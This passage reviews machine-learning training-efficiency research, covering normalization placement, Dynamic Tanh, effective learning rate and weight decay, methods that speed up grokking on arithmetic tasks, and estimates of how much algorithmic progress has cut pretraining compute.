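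Post-norm models need a learning-rate warmup. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a post-norm translation model scored about 34 BLEU with a 4,000-step warmup and 8.45 without one. With a 500-step warmup, it scored 31.16 at one learning rate and 2.77 at twice that rate, so the warmup length needed careful tuning.

Xiong and colleagues traced the problem to the gradients at the start of training. In the backward pass, a normalization layer shrinks the gradient in inverse proportion to the size of the layer's input. In a post-norm network, the input to the last normalization layer is the same size at any depth. In a pre-norm network, the running signal accumulates, and its squared size grows in proportion to the depth $L$, so the gradient in the last block falls as $1/\sqrt{L}$. For 12 layers of width $d$, their formulas put the squared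 size between $7d$ and $19d$, compared with $1.5d$ for post-norm, which makes the pre-norm gradient roughly two to three and a half times smaller. Measurements agreed, with the post-norm gradient staying near 1.6 at every depth and the pre-norm gradient falling as layers were added.

They therefore trained pre-norm models without a warmup. The translation model scored about 34 again, and its ninth checkpoint matched the post-norm model's fifteenth. For BERT, the pre-norm model needed about 500,000 updates to reach a loss that took the post-norm model 700,000. (One sentence in the paper swaps these figures, but the speed-up the paper then reports only makes sense in this order.) The warmup accounted for only 10,000 of the post-norm model's updates, so most of the saving presumably came from the pre-norm model's learning rate, which was three times higher and made the post-norm model diverge.

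The theory fits plain SGD better than Adam, whose steps are about the same size however large the gradient is. Large gradients therefore can't be the whole reason that Adam needs a warmup with post-norm, and Xiong and colleagues call them only one of the reasons. Other researchers had already proposed pre-norm. The analysis showed why it was easier to train and that developers could drop the warmup when using it. Switching to pre-norm can make the final model worse, though, since post-norm models usually do better if they converge, according to *A Survey of Transformers* (2021).

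### Normalizing the inputs to attention

Attention can become unstable in a different way, when its scores grow out of control during training, as they did in the wide Transformers that Yang and colleagues debugged.

Query-key normalization limits the scores by first rescaling the two lists of numbers that attention multiplies together, called the query and the key. If each list has $d$ numbers with a root mean square of 1, their products add up to at most $d$, so the score after the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$ can't exceed $\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 64$ the limit is 8, however large the weights become, unless the layer also has a learned multiplier that raises it. Developers use query-key normalization as a safeguard, and not every model needs it. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, removed it from a 124-million-parameter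 model, which still trained stably. (This team, from Peking University and Ant Group, is not the Moonshot team that scaled up Muon.)

### Replacing normalization with a fixed curve

In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) began by measuring what layer normalization does in trained image and speech networks. They plotted each signal before and after the layer. The points for a single token lie on a straight line, because the layer subtracts one number from all the token's signals and divides the results by another. The layer divides by a larger number when a token's signals are more spread out, so the lines for different tokens have different slopes. Together the lines form an S-shaped curve. About 99 percent of the points lie on its nearly straight middle part, and the layer squashes the few extreme values at either end.

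The curve looks like the hyperbolic tangent, a standard S-shaped function, so they replaced the normalization layer with

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma\,\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

where $\alpha$ is one learned number. With $\alpha = 0.5$, and before the $\gamma$ and $\beta$ adjustments, inputs of 0.2 and 0.4 become about 0.10 and 0.20, while inputs of 50 and 100 both become 1. DyT (short for Dynamic Tanh) treats each signal separately and needs no means or standard deviations.

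Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA language models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. At every size, the final loss with DyT was within 0.01 of that with RMSNorm, and average scores on 15 tasks were the same to three decimal places. To match RMSNorm, they had to add a learned multiplier after the embeddings and adjust the starting value of $\alpha$. Image classifiers did as well or slightly better with DyT, while the largest image generator did slightly worse. Their early measurements suggest that DyT also runs faster. Since the loss didn't improve, any saving has to come from that speed.

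*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) later derived DyT from RMSNorm, and also derived a related function that treats extreme values more as normalization does. Researchers knew what sort of function to look for from Zhu and colleagues' measurement, and *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reported a large automated search for better functions. The search found Derf, a curve based on the cumulative normal distribution, which beat DyT and both common normalization layers on images, speech and DNA sequences.

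### The effective learning rate

Normalization has another consequence, which matters more for training efficiency. Let $w$ be the weights of a layer whose output goes straight into a normalization layer. Multiplying every weight by a positive number $c$ multiplies the layer's output by $c$, and the normalization layer cancels the change. The loss therefore stays the same, $L(cw) = L(w)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $w$ gives

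$$\nabla L(cw) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(w)$$

so doubling the weights halves the gradient. In other words, the gradient shrinks as $1/\|w\|$, where $\|w\|$, the norm of the weights, is the square root of the sum of their squares. Only the direction of $w$ affects what the network computes, so the useful measure of a step is its length relative to $\|w\|$. For SGD the step's length is proportional to $\eta/\|w\|$, and dividing by $\|w\|$ again gives

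$$\text{change in direction} \;\propto\; \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}$$

This ratio is the effective learning rate. If the weights have a norm of 1, the gradient has length 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, one step turns the weights by about 0.1 radians. If the norm is 2, the gradient has length 0.5, so the step has length 0.05 and turns the weights by only 0.025 radians. For Adam, whose steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, the effective learning rate is $\eta/\|w\|$, so doubling the weights halves it. The derivation doesn't apply to layers followed by DyT, because $\tanh(\alpha x)$ changes when the weights grow.

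Without weight decay, the weights grow. Changing only the length of $w$ leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to $w$. By Pythagoras's theorem, a perpendicular step of length $s$ increases $\|w\|^2$ by $s^2$. As $w$ gets longer, learning slows down even if the developer never lowers the learning rate.

Weight decay counteracts this growth. Multiplying the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step reduces $\|w\|^2$ by about $2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2$. The two effects balance when

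$$s^2 = 2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{s}{\|w\|} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, every step eventually turns the weights by about 0.01 radians, or half a degree, whatever their initial size. This follows the $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$ rule, which Kosson and colleagues used to explain why µP needs a particular form of weight decay. With momentum, the steps are only roughly perpendicular to the weights. Apte found that Muon's updates point slightly outward, which makes the weights grow faster.

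Weight decay was traditionally used to prevent overfitting, where a network fits its training examples well and new ones badly. Small weights were supposed to keep the network's function simple. That argument fails in a normalized layer, because scaling the weights up or down doesn't change the function the layer computes. In *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, van Laarhoven (2017) concluded that weight decay doesn't regularize such a network and instead acts through the effective learning rate.

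*Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) supports this with an image classifier. Without weight decay, the effective learning rate of the classifier's first layer fell tenfold during the first 50 passes through the data. With weight decay, it stayed roughly constant between scheduled changes. The effective learning rate accounted for nearly all of the improvement in test accuracy from weight decay. Weight decay therefore helps networks generalize mostly by keeping their effective learning rate from falling. It has a different role in grokking, where it can determine how soon a network generalizes. Apte adds that large language models have far more training tokens than weights, so overfitting is unlikely in any case.

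### Using the effective learning rate in language models

Transformers don't fit the derivation exactly, because their embeddings, output layers and running signal are sensitive to scale. Liu and colleagues tested whether the effective learning rate still governs the loss. They trained a reference model, then three more with very different learning-rate schedules, and resized the weights at every step so that $\eta/\|W\|$ matched the reference run. For models of 124 million and 586 million parameters, the loss curves differed from the reference by 0.002 to 0.004 on average. Changing only the random seed of the smaller model made a difference of 0.011 to 0.016. Across 26 comparisons, with models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters and three optimizers, the average difference was always below 0.005.

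They also trained a model without weight decay, adjusting the learning rate so that the effective learning rate matched that of a run with weight decay. The loss curves then agreed to within 0.005 on average, so nearly all of weight decay's effect on the loss came from changing the effective learning rate.

The simple derivation doesn't fully explain the match. Liu and colleagues made a model less sensitive to the scale of its weights by fixing the learned multipliers in its normalization layers. This should have improved the agreement, but the average difference rose from 0.005 to 0.018, and they don't know why. They don't claim a speed-up, but one of their experiments suggests that one is possible. A run whose weights grew faster late in training, making the effective learning rate fall more steeply, finished with a lower loss than a run with ordinary weight decay.

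Three other studies from 2026 change the size of the weights to speed up training. *MuonGS* (Glentis, Li and Hong, 2026) examines training in which nothing limits the weights. Muon's updates have a roughly fixed size, so in the worst case the weights grow in proportion to the number of steps, $t$, and the effective learning rate falls as $1/t$. Steps 10,000 to 20,000 then move the weights no further, relative to their size, than steps 1,000 to 2,000. A higher learning rate hardly helps, because it also makes the weights grow faster. In a 160-million-parameter model, raising it sixteenfold increased the sum of the effective learning rates over 20,000 steps only from 0.165 to 0.190. The best runs with weight decay reached sums of 0.3 to 0.4 and a lower loss.

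Their optimizer, MuonGS, removes the part of each update that points along the weights. The remaining perpendicular part still makes the weights grow, but only as $\sqrt{t}$. Glentis and colleagues compared MuonGS with Muon plus Hyperball, which holds each weight matrix at a fixed norm. On ordinary Transformers of 160 million and 400 million parameters, they estimate that the Hyperball version would need up to 1.15 times as many tokens to match MuonGS. The advantage appeared in the longer runs, which used up to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. MuonGS also reached a lower loss on a mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion parameters, 135 million of them active.

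Weight decay can also make the weights too small late in training. In Apte's largest run with standard decay, the learning rate fell tenfold, but the weights shrank by about 60 percent from their peak, so the effective learning rate fell only about fourfold. Apte multiplies the decay by the current learning rate divided by its peak value, so the decay weakens as the learning rate falls and the weights stay about the same size. He tested this on mixture-of-experts models with 73 million to 932 million parameters. The smallest model matched standard Muon's best loss in 21.7 percent fewer steps, and the largest did so in 29.4 percent fewer. But he used a decay strength of 0.1 for both methods, and tuning it separately for the standard version might narrow the gap.

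Apte reached the rule by a different argument. Constant decay keeps pulling the weights toward zero even at the minimum of the loss. If the loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, gradient descent with constant decay settles at $w = 0.91$, while his version reaches the minimum at $w = 1$. Aaron Defazio had already proposed the same rule to counteract gradients that grow late in training, and Thinking Machines Lab used a similar one for its Inkling model.

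The timing of weight decay matters too. Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, applied weight decay to a 1.4-billion-parameter model for the first 44 percent of training and turned it off. At that point the model's loss was 0.26 higher than without decay. It caught up after 73 percent of training, and its final loss was 0.0275 lower than without decay and 0.0264 lower than with the best constant decay they tried. The decay had left the weights smaller, so each later step turned them further. They got a similar improvement in a 162-million-parameter model when they held the weights at a fixed norm and copied only the relative step sizes from an earlier run with temporary decay.

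| Study | Model sizes (parameters) | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 100 million to 1 billion | Runs with the same effective learning rate | None claimed |
| Glentis and colleagues | 160 and 400 million | Muon with fixed-norm weights | Up to 1.15 in tokens |
| Apte | 73 to 932 million | Muon with constant decay | 1.3 to 1.4 in steps |
| Arefin and colleagues | 162 million to 3.4 billion | Best of no decay and constant decay | Loss lower by 0.006 to 0.024 with decay in the first 10 percent of training |

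By the refitted Chinchilla formula, the 0.0264 reduction in loss at 1.4 billion parameters would otherwise take roughly 1.3 times the computation. This is only a rough conversion, because the formula comes from runs on different text. Most of Arefin and colleagues' runs used a single random seed, and at 405 million and 1.4 billion parameters the lower loss brought no clear advantage on later tests of ability. The gains in the table probably can't be multiplied together, since all three methods change the effective learning rate over the course of a run.

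### Safety uses

The clearest use so far is in interpretability. *SCALAR* (2025), a study of small language models, measures how strongly each output of a block depends on each input. Layer normalization makes this calculation awkward because each output depends on the mean and spread of all the signals. The study makes the calculation practical by replacing layer normalization with DyT, which treats every signal separately. A developer would have to train a model with DyT from the start to benefit, but the LLaMA results suggest that this would do little harm to performance.

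The effective learning rate can also improve forecasts of the loss. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the loss from the learning-rate schedule, using runs with and without weight decay, and applied it to runs with Hyperball. The error was about twelve times smaller with the effective learning rate than with the ordinary one. They recommend using the effective learning rate to design better training schedules too, so publishing the improved forecast would also give developers a way to save computation.

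Neither result shows much about what a model has learned. Liu and colleagues warn that two runs with matching losses may differ in their weights, internal representations and performance on later tasks. To find out whether two training methods produce models with the same tendencies, a safety researcher would have to test the models directly.

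## Grokking: methods that shorten delayed generalization

A network's accuracy on new examples usually rises along with its accuracy on the training examples, but in some small experiments it rises long after the network has fitted its training examples perfectly. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. They have reported speed-ups of up to fifty-fold from methods that shorten the delay, far more than any optimizer or scaling rule has achieved. Nearly all of these results come from tiny arithmetic problems, and there is little sign that the methods make useful models cheaper to train.

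### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a Transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in the missing entries of mathematical tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where $x/y$ is the whole number from 0 to 96 that gives $x$ when multiplied by $y$, after removing multiples of 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because $2 \times 49 = 98 = 97 + 1$. The researchers trained the network on half of the table's $97 \times 96 = 9{,}312$ entries and tested it on the other half. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11.

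The network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. It barely generalized to the held-out half until about step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to reach the same accuracy on it. With 512 equations in a batch, a million steps is about 110,000 passes through the 4,656 training equations. The researchers left out weight decay in this run to emphasize how late generalization can begin. In other experiments, weight decay more than halved the training data the network needed, compared with most other changes they tried.

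The delay also depends on how much of the table is in the training set. On a task that combines rearrangements of five objects, when the network trained on 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 percent would multiply the time by between five and eight. With much more data, the delay mostly disappeared, and accuracy on the training set and on the rest of the table rose together.

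### Weight size and competing circuits

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) gives an early explanation based on the size of the weights. It plots training and test loss against the norm of the weights. As the norm grows, training loss typically falls steeply and then stays flat, while test loss is U-shaped and low only at intermediate norms. A network that starts with large weights can fit its training examples where the training loss is flat but the test loss is still high. The gradient there is almost zero, so the weights move only slowly toward the norms where test loss is low, driven mostly by weight decay.

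This accounts for much of the effect of weight decay. At the default settings of Power and colleagues, a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1, each step multiplies the weights by 0.999. If the gradient contributes nothing, the weights halve in about 700 steps. With a decay strength of 0.01, halving takes about 69,000 steps. The explanation also suggests preventing the delay by keeping the weights at a suitable size from the start. *Omnigrok* reports removing the delay on arithmetic tasks and producing it on images, text and molecules, where it doesn't normally occur.

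Varma and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation, based on two circuits, or groups of weights that together carry out a computation. As Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob summarize it, the network quickly forms a circuit that memorizes the training examples, while a circuit that generalizes takes longer to form and then dominates the output. Varma and colleagues think the generalizing circuit comes to dominate because it produces its answers with smaller weights, which weight decay favours.

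The two explanations are compatible, but neither covers every case. Networks can generalize late without any weight decay, and sometimes while their weights are growing.

### When rounding errors stop the learning

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, asked why networks often fail to grok at all without weight decay. They traced the failure to the softmax function, the last step in most classifiers and language models, which turns the network's scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

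$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The loss on a training example is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds all the others combined. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower this loss by scaling up all its scores. Raising a margin from 2 to 4 cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018 without changing any answers. Prieto and colleagues found that after a network has fitted its training examples, the gradient points largely in the direction that scales up the scores, which is usually the direction of the existing weights.

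The margin therefore keeps growing until rounding interferes. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1, and $e^{-m}$ falls below that when $m$ passes 16.6. The computed loss and the gradient for the right answer then become zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In their experiments on addition modulo 113, generalization stopped when collapse began, and it stopped later with 64-bit arithmetic.

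One of their two proposed remedies, StableMax, replaces the exponential with a function that grows only linearly, so small terms don't vanish. A network trained on 40 percent of the addition table without weight decay had done no better than random guessing on the held-out entries, but with StableMax it generalized. Its weights grew substantially as it generalized, which shows that grokking doesn't require the weights to shrink.

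The second remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left(\nabla \mathcal{L} - \frac{\theta_t \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}}{\theta_t \cdot \theta_t}\,\theta_t\right)$$

Suppose the weights are (3, 4) and the gradient is (−1, −3). Multiplying matching entries and adding gives −15, and dividing by $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$ gives −0.6. The part of the gradient along the weights is −0.6 times (3, 4), or (−1.8, −2.4), and subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6). The full gradient has a length of about 3.2, and the useful part has a length of 1. On one arithmetic task, SGD that removed the part along the weights reached 100 percent test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial phase of memorizing.

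*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) describes a simpler repair. Standard software computes the right answer's gradient as $1/(1+e^{-m}) - 1$, which rounds to zero when $m$ is large, so the paper replaces it with the algebraically identical $-e^{-m}/(1+e^{-m})$, which does not. This change also removed the sudden loss spikes that often interrupt grokking experiments. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, average test accuracy rose from 94 to 100 percent. On a harder task without weight decay, a spike cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 61 to 23 percent, while the repaired network reached 85 percent.

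### Grokfast: amplifying the slow part of the gradient

Grokfast starts from the shape of the training curves. Since a network memorizes quickly and generalizes slowly, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, guessed that the fast-changing part of the gradient produces the memorizing and the slow-changing part the generalizing. They amplify the slow part by keeping a running average $\mu$ of past gradients and adding a multiple of it to the current gradient $g_t$:

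$$\mu_t = \alpha\mu_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,g_t, \qquad \hat g_t = g_t + \lambda\mu_t$$

The optimizer then uses $\hat g_t$ in place of $g_t$. Here $\lambda$ sets the amplification and is unrelated to weight decay. The table shows two weights over four steps, with $\alpha = 0.9$, $\lambda = 2$ and an average that starts at zero. One weight has a steady gradient of 1, and the other's gradient alternates between 1 and −1.

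| Step | Steady gradient | Its average | Passed to optimizer | Alternating gradient | Its average | Passed to optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.100 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.190 | 1.38 | −1 | −0.010 | −1.02 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.271 | 1.54 | 1 | 0.091 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.344 | 1.69 | −1 | −0.018 | −1.04 |

If this continues, the steady gradient ends up three times as large, while the alternating one grows by only about 10 percent.

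Lee and colleagues tested Grokfast on multiplication modulo 97 with a two-layer Transformer. Ordinary training took 39,890 steps to reach 95 percent accuracy on held-out examples. A version of Grokfast that averages the last 100 gradients took 2,940 steps, 13.6 times fewer. Adding weight decay cut this to about 790 steps, 50.5 times fewer than ordinary training. Each step took 2.4 times as long, so training was about 20 times faster overall. A version that keeps a running average instead of storing the last 100 gradients needs far less memory. Training on only the slow part of the gradient, without the original gradient, never converged.

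The fiftyfold speedup depends heavily on how slow the ordinary run was. *NeuralGrok* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2025) retested Grokfast on similar Transformers, with a little weight decay for every method. Ordinary training in that test needed only 1,280 steps on multiplication modulo 97. The table shows how many steps each method took to first reach 95 percent test accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary training | Grokfast, last 100 gradients | Grokfast, running average | NeuralGrok |
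|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ (mod 97) | 1,650 | 1,780 | 1,820 | 900 |
| $a-b$ (mod 97) | 4,330 | 2,990 | 1,340 | 1,467 |
| $a \times b$ (mod 97) | 1,280 | 1,150 | 1,400 | 918 |
| $a^2-b$ (mod 97) | 4,820 | 3,830 | 2,730 | 1,845 |
| $ac+bd-e$ (mod 7) | Failed | 8,853 | Failed | 1,896 |

Grokfast was at best about three times as fast as ordinary training, and it was slower on addition. Zhou and colleagues used the settings that Lee and colleagues recommended, which may not suit every task, and found that both versions of Grokfast were sensitive to the choice of settings.

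NeuralGrok, the researchers' own method, replaces the fixed rule with a small second network that learns to rescale each entry of the gradient. The researchers hold back 2 percent of the training data and train the second network so that the main network's next step lowers the loss on those examples. NeuralGrok took up to 2.95 times fewer steps than ordinary training, but step counts leave out the second network's computation. Part of its advantage comes from fixing the gradient's length at every step, which by itself let ordinary training solve the hardest task. The learned rule carried over poorly even from addition to subtraction, so a developer would have to retrain the second network for each new problem.

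### Equalizing the directions of the gradient

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob attribute the delay to gradient descent learning some features much more slowly than others. In a small linear model with two input features, one of which varies little, ordinary gradient descent soon separates the training examples but corrects the weight on the low-variance feature very slowly. If that feature has variance $\varepsilon$, each step multiplies the remaining error in its weight by $1 - \eta\varepsilon$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, halving the error takes about 6,900 steps. If both weights are corrected at the same rate, the factor is $1-\eta$, and halving the error takes 7 steps.

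The gradients of a real network learning addition modulo 97 were similarly uneven, with the largest singular value far above the smallest throughout training. Egalitarian Gradient Descent, the researchers' October 2025 method, sets all the singular values to 1. On modular addition and multiplication, it generalized after a few passes through the data, while plain SGD stalled for a long time. It did the same on sparse parity, in which the network has to find the two to four bits in a long string that determine the answer. The method has no settings to tune, but decomposing the gradient matrix takes extra computation, so the researchers switch it off once the network has generalized.

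This is essentially Muon's update, which Jordan had used to set speed records a year earlier. Grokking researchers therefore arrived at a useful optimizer that developers already had.

### Does any of this help realistic training?

Lee and colleagues also tested Grokfast outside arithmetic. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, it shortened the delay by a factor of 22 and raised the final accuracy from 89.8 to 91.2 percent. On QM9, a collection of molecules, the validation loss fell sooner and further. On IMDb film reviews, a small LSTM generalized faster and reached a better validation loss. But these tests used the *Omnigrok* setups, which researchers had altered to produce grokking. For example, the LSTM groks only if its starting weights are unusually large. A developer who wanted a good digit classifier would leave out the alteration, and even a small network trained normally on all of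 MNIST does much better than 91 percent.

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob report that networks trained with their method also grokked faster than those trained with Grokfast, in tests that included the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues tested only arithmetic and left language models for future work. Barron and colleagues tested their repair on arithmetic too, including a case in which a small network learns to copy another. They note that margins as extreme as those in their experiments are uncommon in standard large-scale training. None of these experiments shows a gain in language-model pretraining.

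These methods would probably gain little in language model pretraining. The network that Power and colleagues trained had about 86 parameters for every training equation, so it could easily memorize them all, whereas a language model trained by the Chinchilla rule has 20 tokens for every parameter. Prieto and colleagues showed that ease of memorizing matters by changing only how they wrote the numbers in modular addition. When each number was a list of 14 random bits instead of a list with one entry per possible number, the network generalized without a delay. Softmax collapse also seems unlikely in pretraining, since it begins when the loss on an example is about 0.00000006, and a language model's average loss is close to 2.

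Even on arithmetic, the reported speed-ups are hard to interpret because ordinary training varies widely. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on 20 percent of the addition table modulo 97. When only the random seed changed, the delay in a two-layer network ranged from 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and one run in five did not generalize within 400,000 steps. Replacing one common activation function (the curve a network applies to its signals between layers) with another made the delay 4.3 times shorter at one setting. At another setting, with stronger weight decay and a narrower network, the same replacement prevented grokking.

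Manir and Rupa first measured a 2.2-fold difference in delay between a Transformer and a simpler network, but the difference fell to 1.11-fold once each had suitable settings. They conclude that weight decay matters most and works only within a narrow range. A two- or threefold speed-up over a single baseline could therefore come from the baseline's settings, much as it did when researchers compared optimizers with a poorly tuned AdamW.

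Removing the part of an update that points along the weights helps somewhat in realistic training, as the MuonGS experiments on small language models showed. But the idea came from work on normalized layers, and researchers were using similar corrections by 2021, before anyone had published on grokking.

### Nanda's prediction and the safety case

Neel Nanda and his colleagues reverse-engineered a small Transformer that had learned modular addition, and found that it represented the numbers as combinations of waves. During a 2023 debate about publishing interpretability research, Nanda said he would be surprised if his grokking research were directly useful for capabilities.

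The evidence since then mostly supports him. The closest thing to a practical by-product is the softmax repair. Nanda and colleagues had attributed the loss spikes to a very similar rounding problem and avoided it with 64-bit arithmetic. Three years later, Barron and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a correction that any developer can use, though its benefit outside toy problems is unproven. Egalitarian Gradient Descent is the better reason for caution, because research on grokking would have produced a new optimizer for language models if someone had derived it before Muon existed. But it came from a theory of why generalization is slow. Working out the algorithm inside a finished network, as Nanda did, gives much less guidance on how to train one.

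The safety argument for studying grokking is that developers need to know when a network has stopped memorizing and learned a general rule. A model that behaves well on familiar examples may have learned only those examples. With modular arithmetic, a researcher can check for this by testing the network on the rest of the table, but no held-out set covers every input a deployed model will receive. Manir and Rupa also say that grokking raises the question of when generalization can be trusted.

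Researchers disagree about whether loss curves can predict grokking. Prieto and colleagues cite Mallinar and colleagues (2024), who found that training and test losses can't, while Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob cite others who think that patterns early in the learning curve can. A signal from inside the network would help predict it. Nanda and colleagues found measures that change gradually before test accuracy suddenly jumps, but they could define them only because they had already worked out the network's algorithm. Zhou and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. They calculate $-\sum_i |g_i| \ln |g_i|$ over the entries of the gradient, and on addition modulo 97 it rose while the network memorized and fell while it generalized.

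## How much of AI's efficiency progress came from this research

In careful comparisons, the correction to the scaling laws cut training compute by a factor of two or three, while better optimizers, weight decay and transferred settings mostly cut it by less than a factor of 1.5. How much these gains matter depends on the total savings from all improvements in training.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

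Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2014 and 2023, better methods of pretraining improved language models as much as 22,000 times more computation would have done. They collected results for 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, on three standard collections of text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year:

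$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the year of publication, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $g_N$ and $g_D$ are growth rates fitted to the data. Since computation is proportional to $ND$, the computation needed to reach a given loss shrinks by a factor of $e^{g_N+g_D}$ each year. Ho and colleagues found that this computation halves about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

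The 22,000-fold figure extends this trend over the whole period, and small changes in the halving time alter it greatly. It corresponds to a halving time of 7.8 months, the median across Ho and colleagues' ten best statistical models, sustained for a little over nine years. A halving time of 8.4 months gives about 11,000-fold, and the two ends of the confidence interval give about 34 million-fold and 230-fold. Ho and colleagues saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

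Ho has since described further problems in an essay for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. The statistical model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this false assumption could badly bias the result, and Ho concedes that the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower. The method also can't separate gains from better algorithms from gains from better training text.

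Even at 22,000-fold, better methods contributed less to the improvement than the computation used for training, which grew about a million-fold over the same period. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* found a similar imbalance.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the computation used to train the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the estimated gains from better methods, whether shared across the industry or kept within one company.

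### Rebuilding the total from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring individual inventions. They ran ablation experiments, in which researchers replace one part of a working system and measure how much worse it performs. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped in older parts one at a time, trying at least three learning rates for each version. They measured each part's compute-equivalent gain at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

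The largest efficiency gain from a single change, a factor of 1.87, came from normalizing the input to each block instead of the running signal. The smallest, a factor of less than 1.05, came from newer learning-rate schedules.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separately measured gains predicts a 21.7-fold advantage for the Transformer over the LSTM at this loss, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the old engine, so the test exaggerates the new engine's contribution. In a similar test of four updates to the Transformer, the product of the separate gains was 3.55, but the four updates together gave a gain of only 1.33. That shortfall is less certain, because comparing individual training curves instead of fitted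 ones gives a combined gain of 2.7.

The 7.9-fold gain is far smaller than 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues took three more gains from the literature: about 2-fold from mixture-of-experts designs, 3-fold from better text and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together with the measured gain, these come to about 76-fold.

They closed most of the gap by letting some gains grow with the budget. At their 2023 budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, they estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla correction and a 2.6-fold gain from everything that doesn't depend on scale. The product is about 3,360, or 11.7 doublings, of which the Transformer accounts for 8.5, the Chinchilla correction for 1.9 and the rest for 1.4.

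The 352 is the weak point because it extends the LSTM curve, measured with less than $10^{17}$ FLOPs, to a budget over 100,000 times larger. Changing the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOPs fixed, gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930. The small experiments also use a very high target loss of 5.3, at which a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about half a percent, so the ablations compare barely useful models. The ranking is more reliable than the total, since the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction together made up most of the gain however Gundlach and colleagues varied the exponent.

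### Better data or better recipes

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. Beren Millidge, who has worked in the field, argues that most of the supposed algorithmic progress came from data. His example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes the difference almost entirely to larger datasets that better match the skills people test. He proposed checking this by training models with old and new recipes on both old and new data.

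In September 2026, researchers ran an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published training recipe (the architecture, optimizer, starting weights and learning-rate schedule) and one public collection of text. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, with budgets of up to $10^{19}$ FLOPs. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because a loss measured on one collection of text would favour models trained on similar text. At the largest budget, the newest data gave a 12.0-fold gain over the 2019 data, while the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain over the 2019 recipe.

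These gains don't multiply either. The researchers estimated that changing both gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the two separate gains gives 44-fold. They also tuned little besides the learning rate, and a different set of benchmarks could have favoured different data.

The balance may differ for large models. They can learn from more of the poor text, so careful selection may matter less as models grow. Still, the recipe gain of 3.7 is close to the 1.33 to 2.7 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for updates to the Transformer. Both results support the conclusion that, for small training runs, years of changes to the recipe have reduced the compute needed only a few-fold.

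### Where the gains came from

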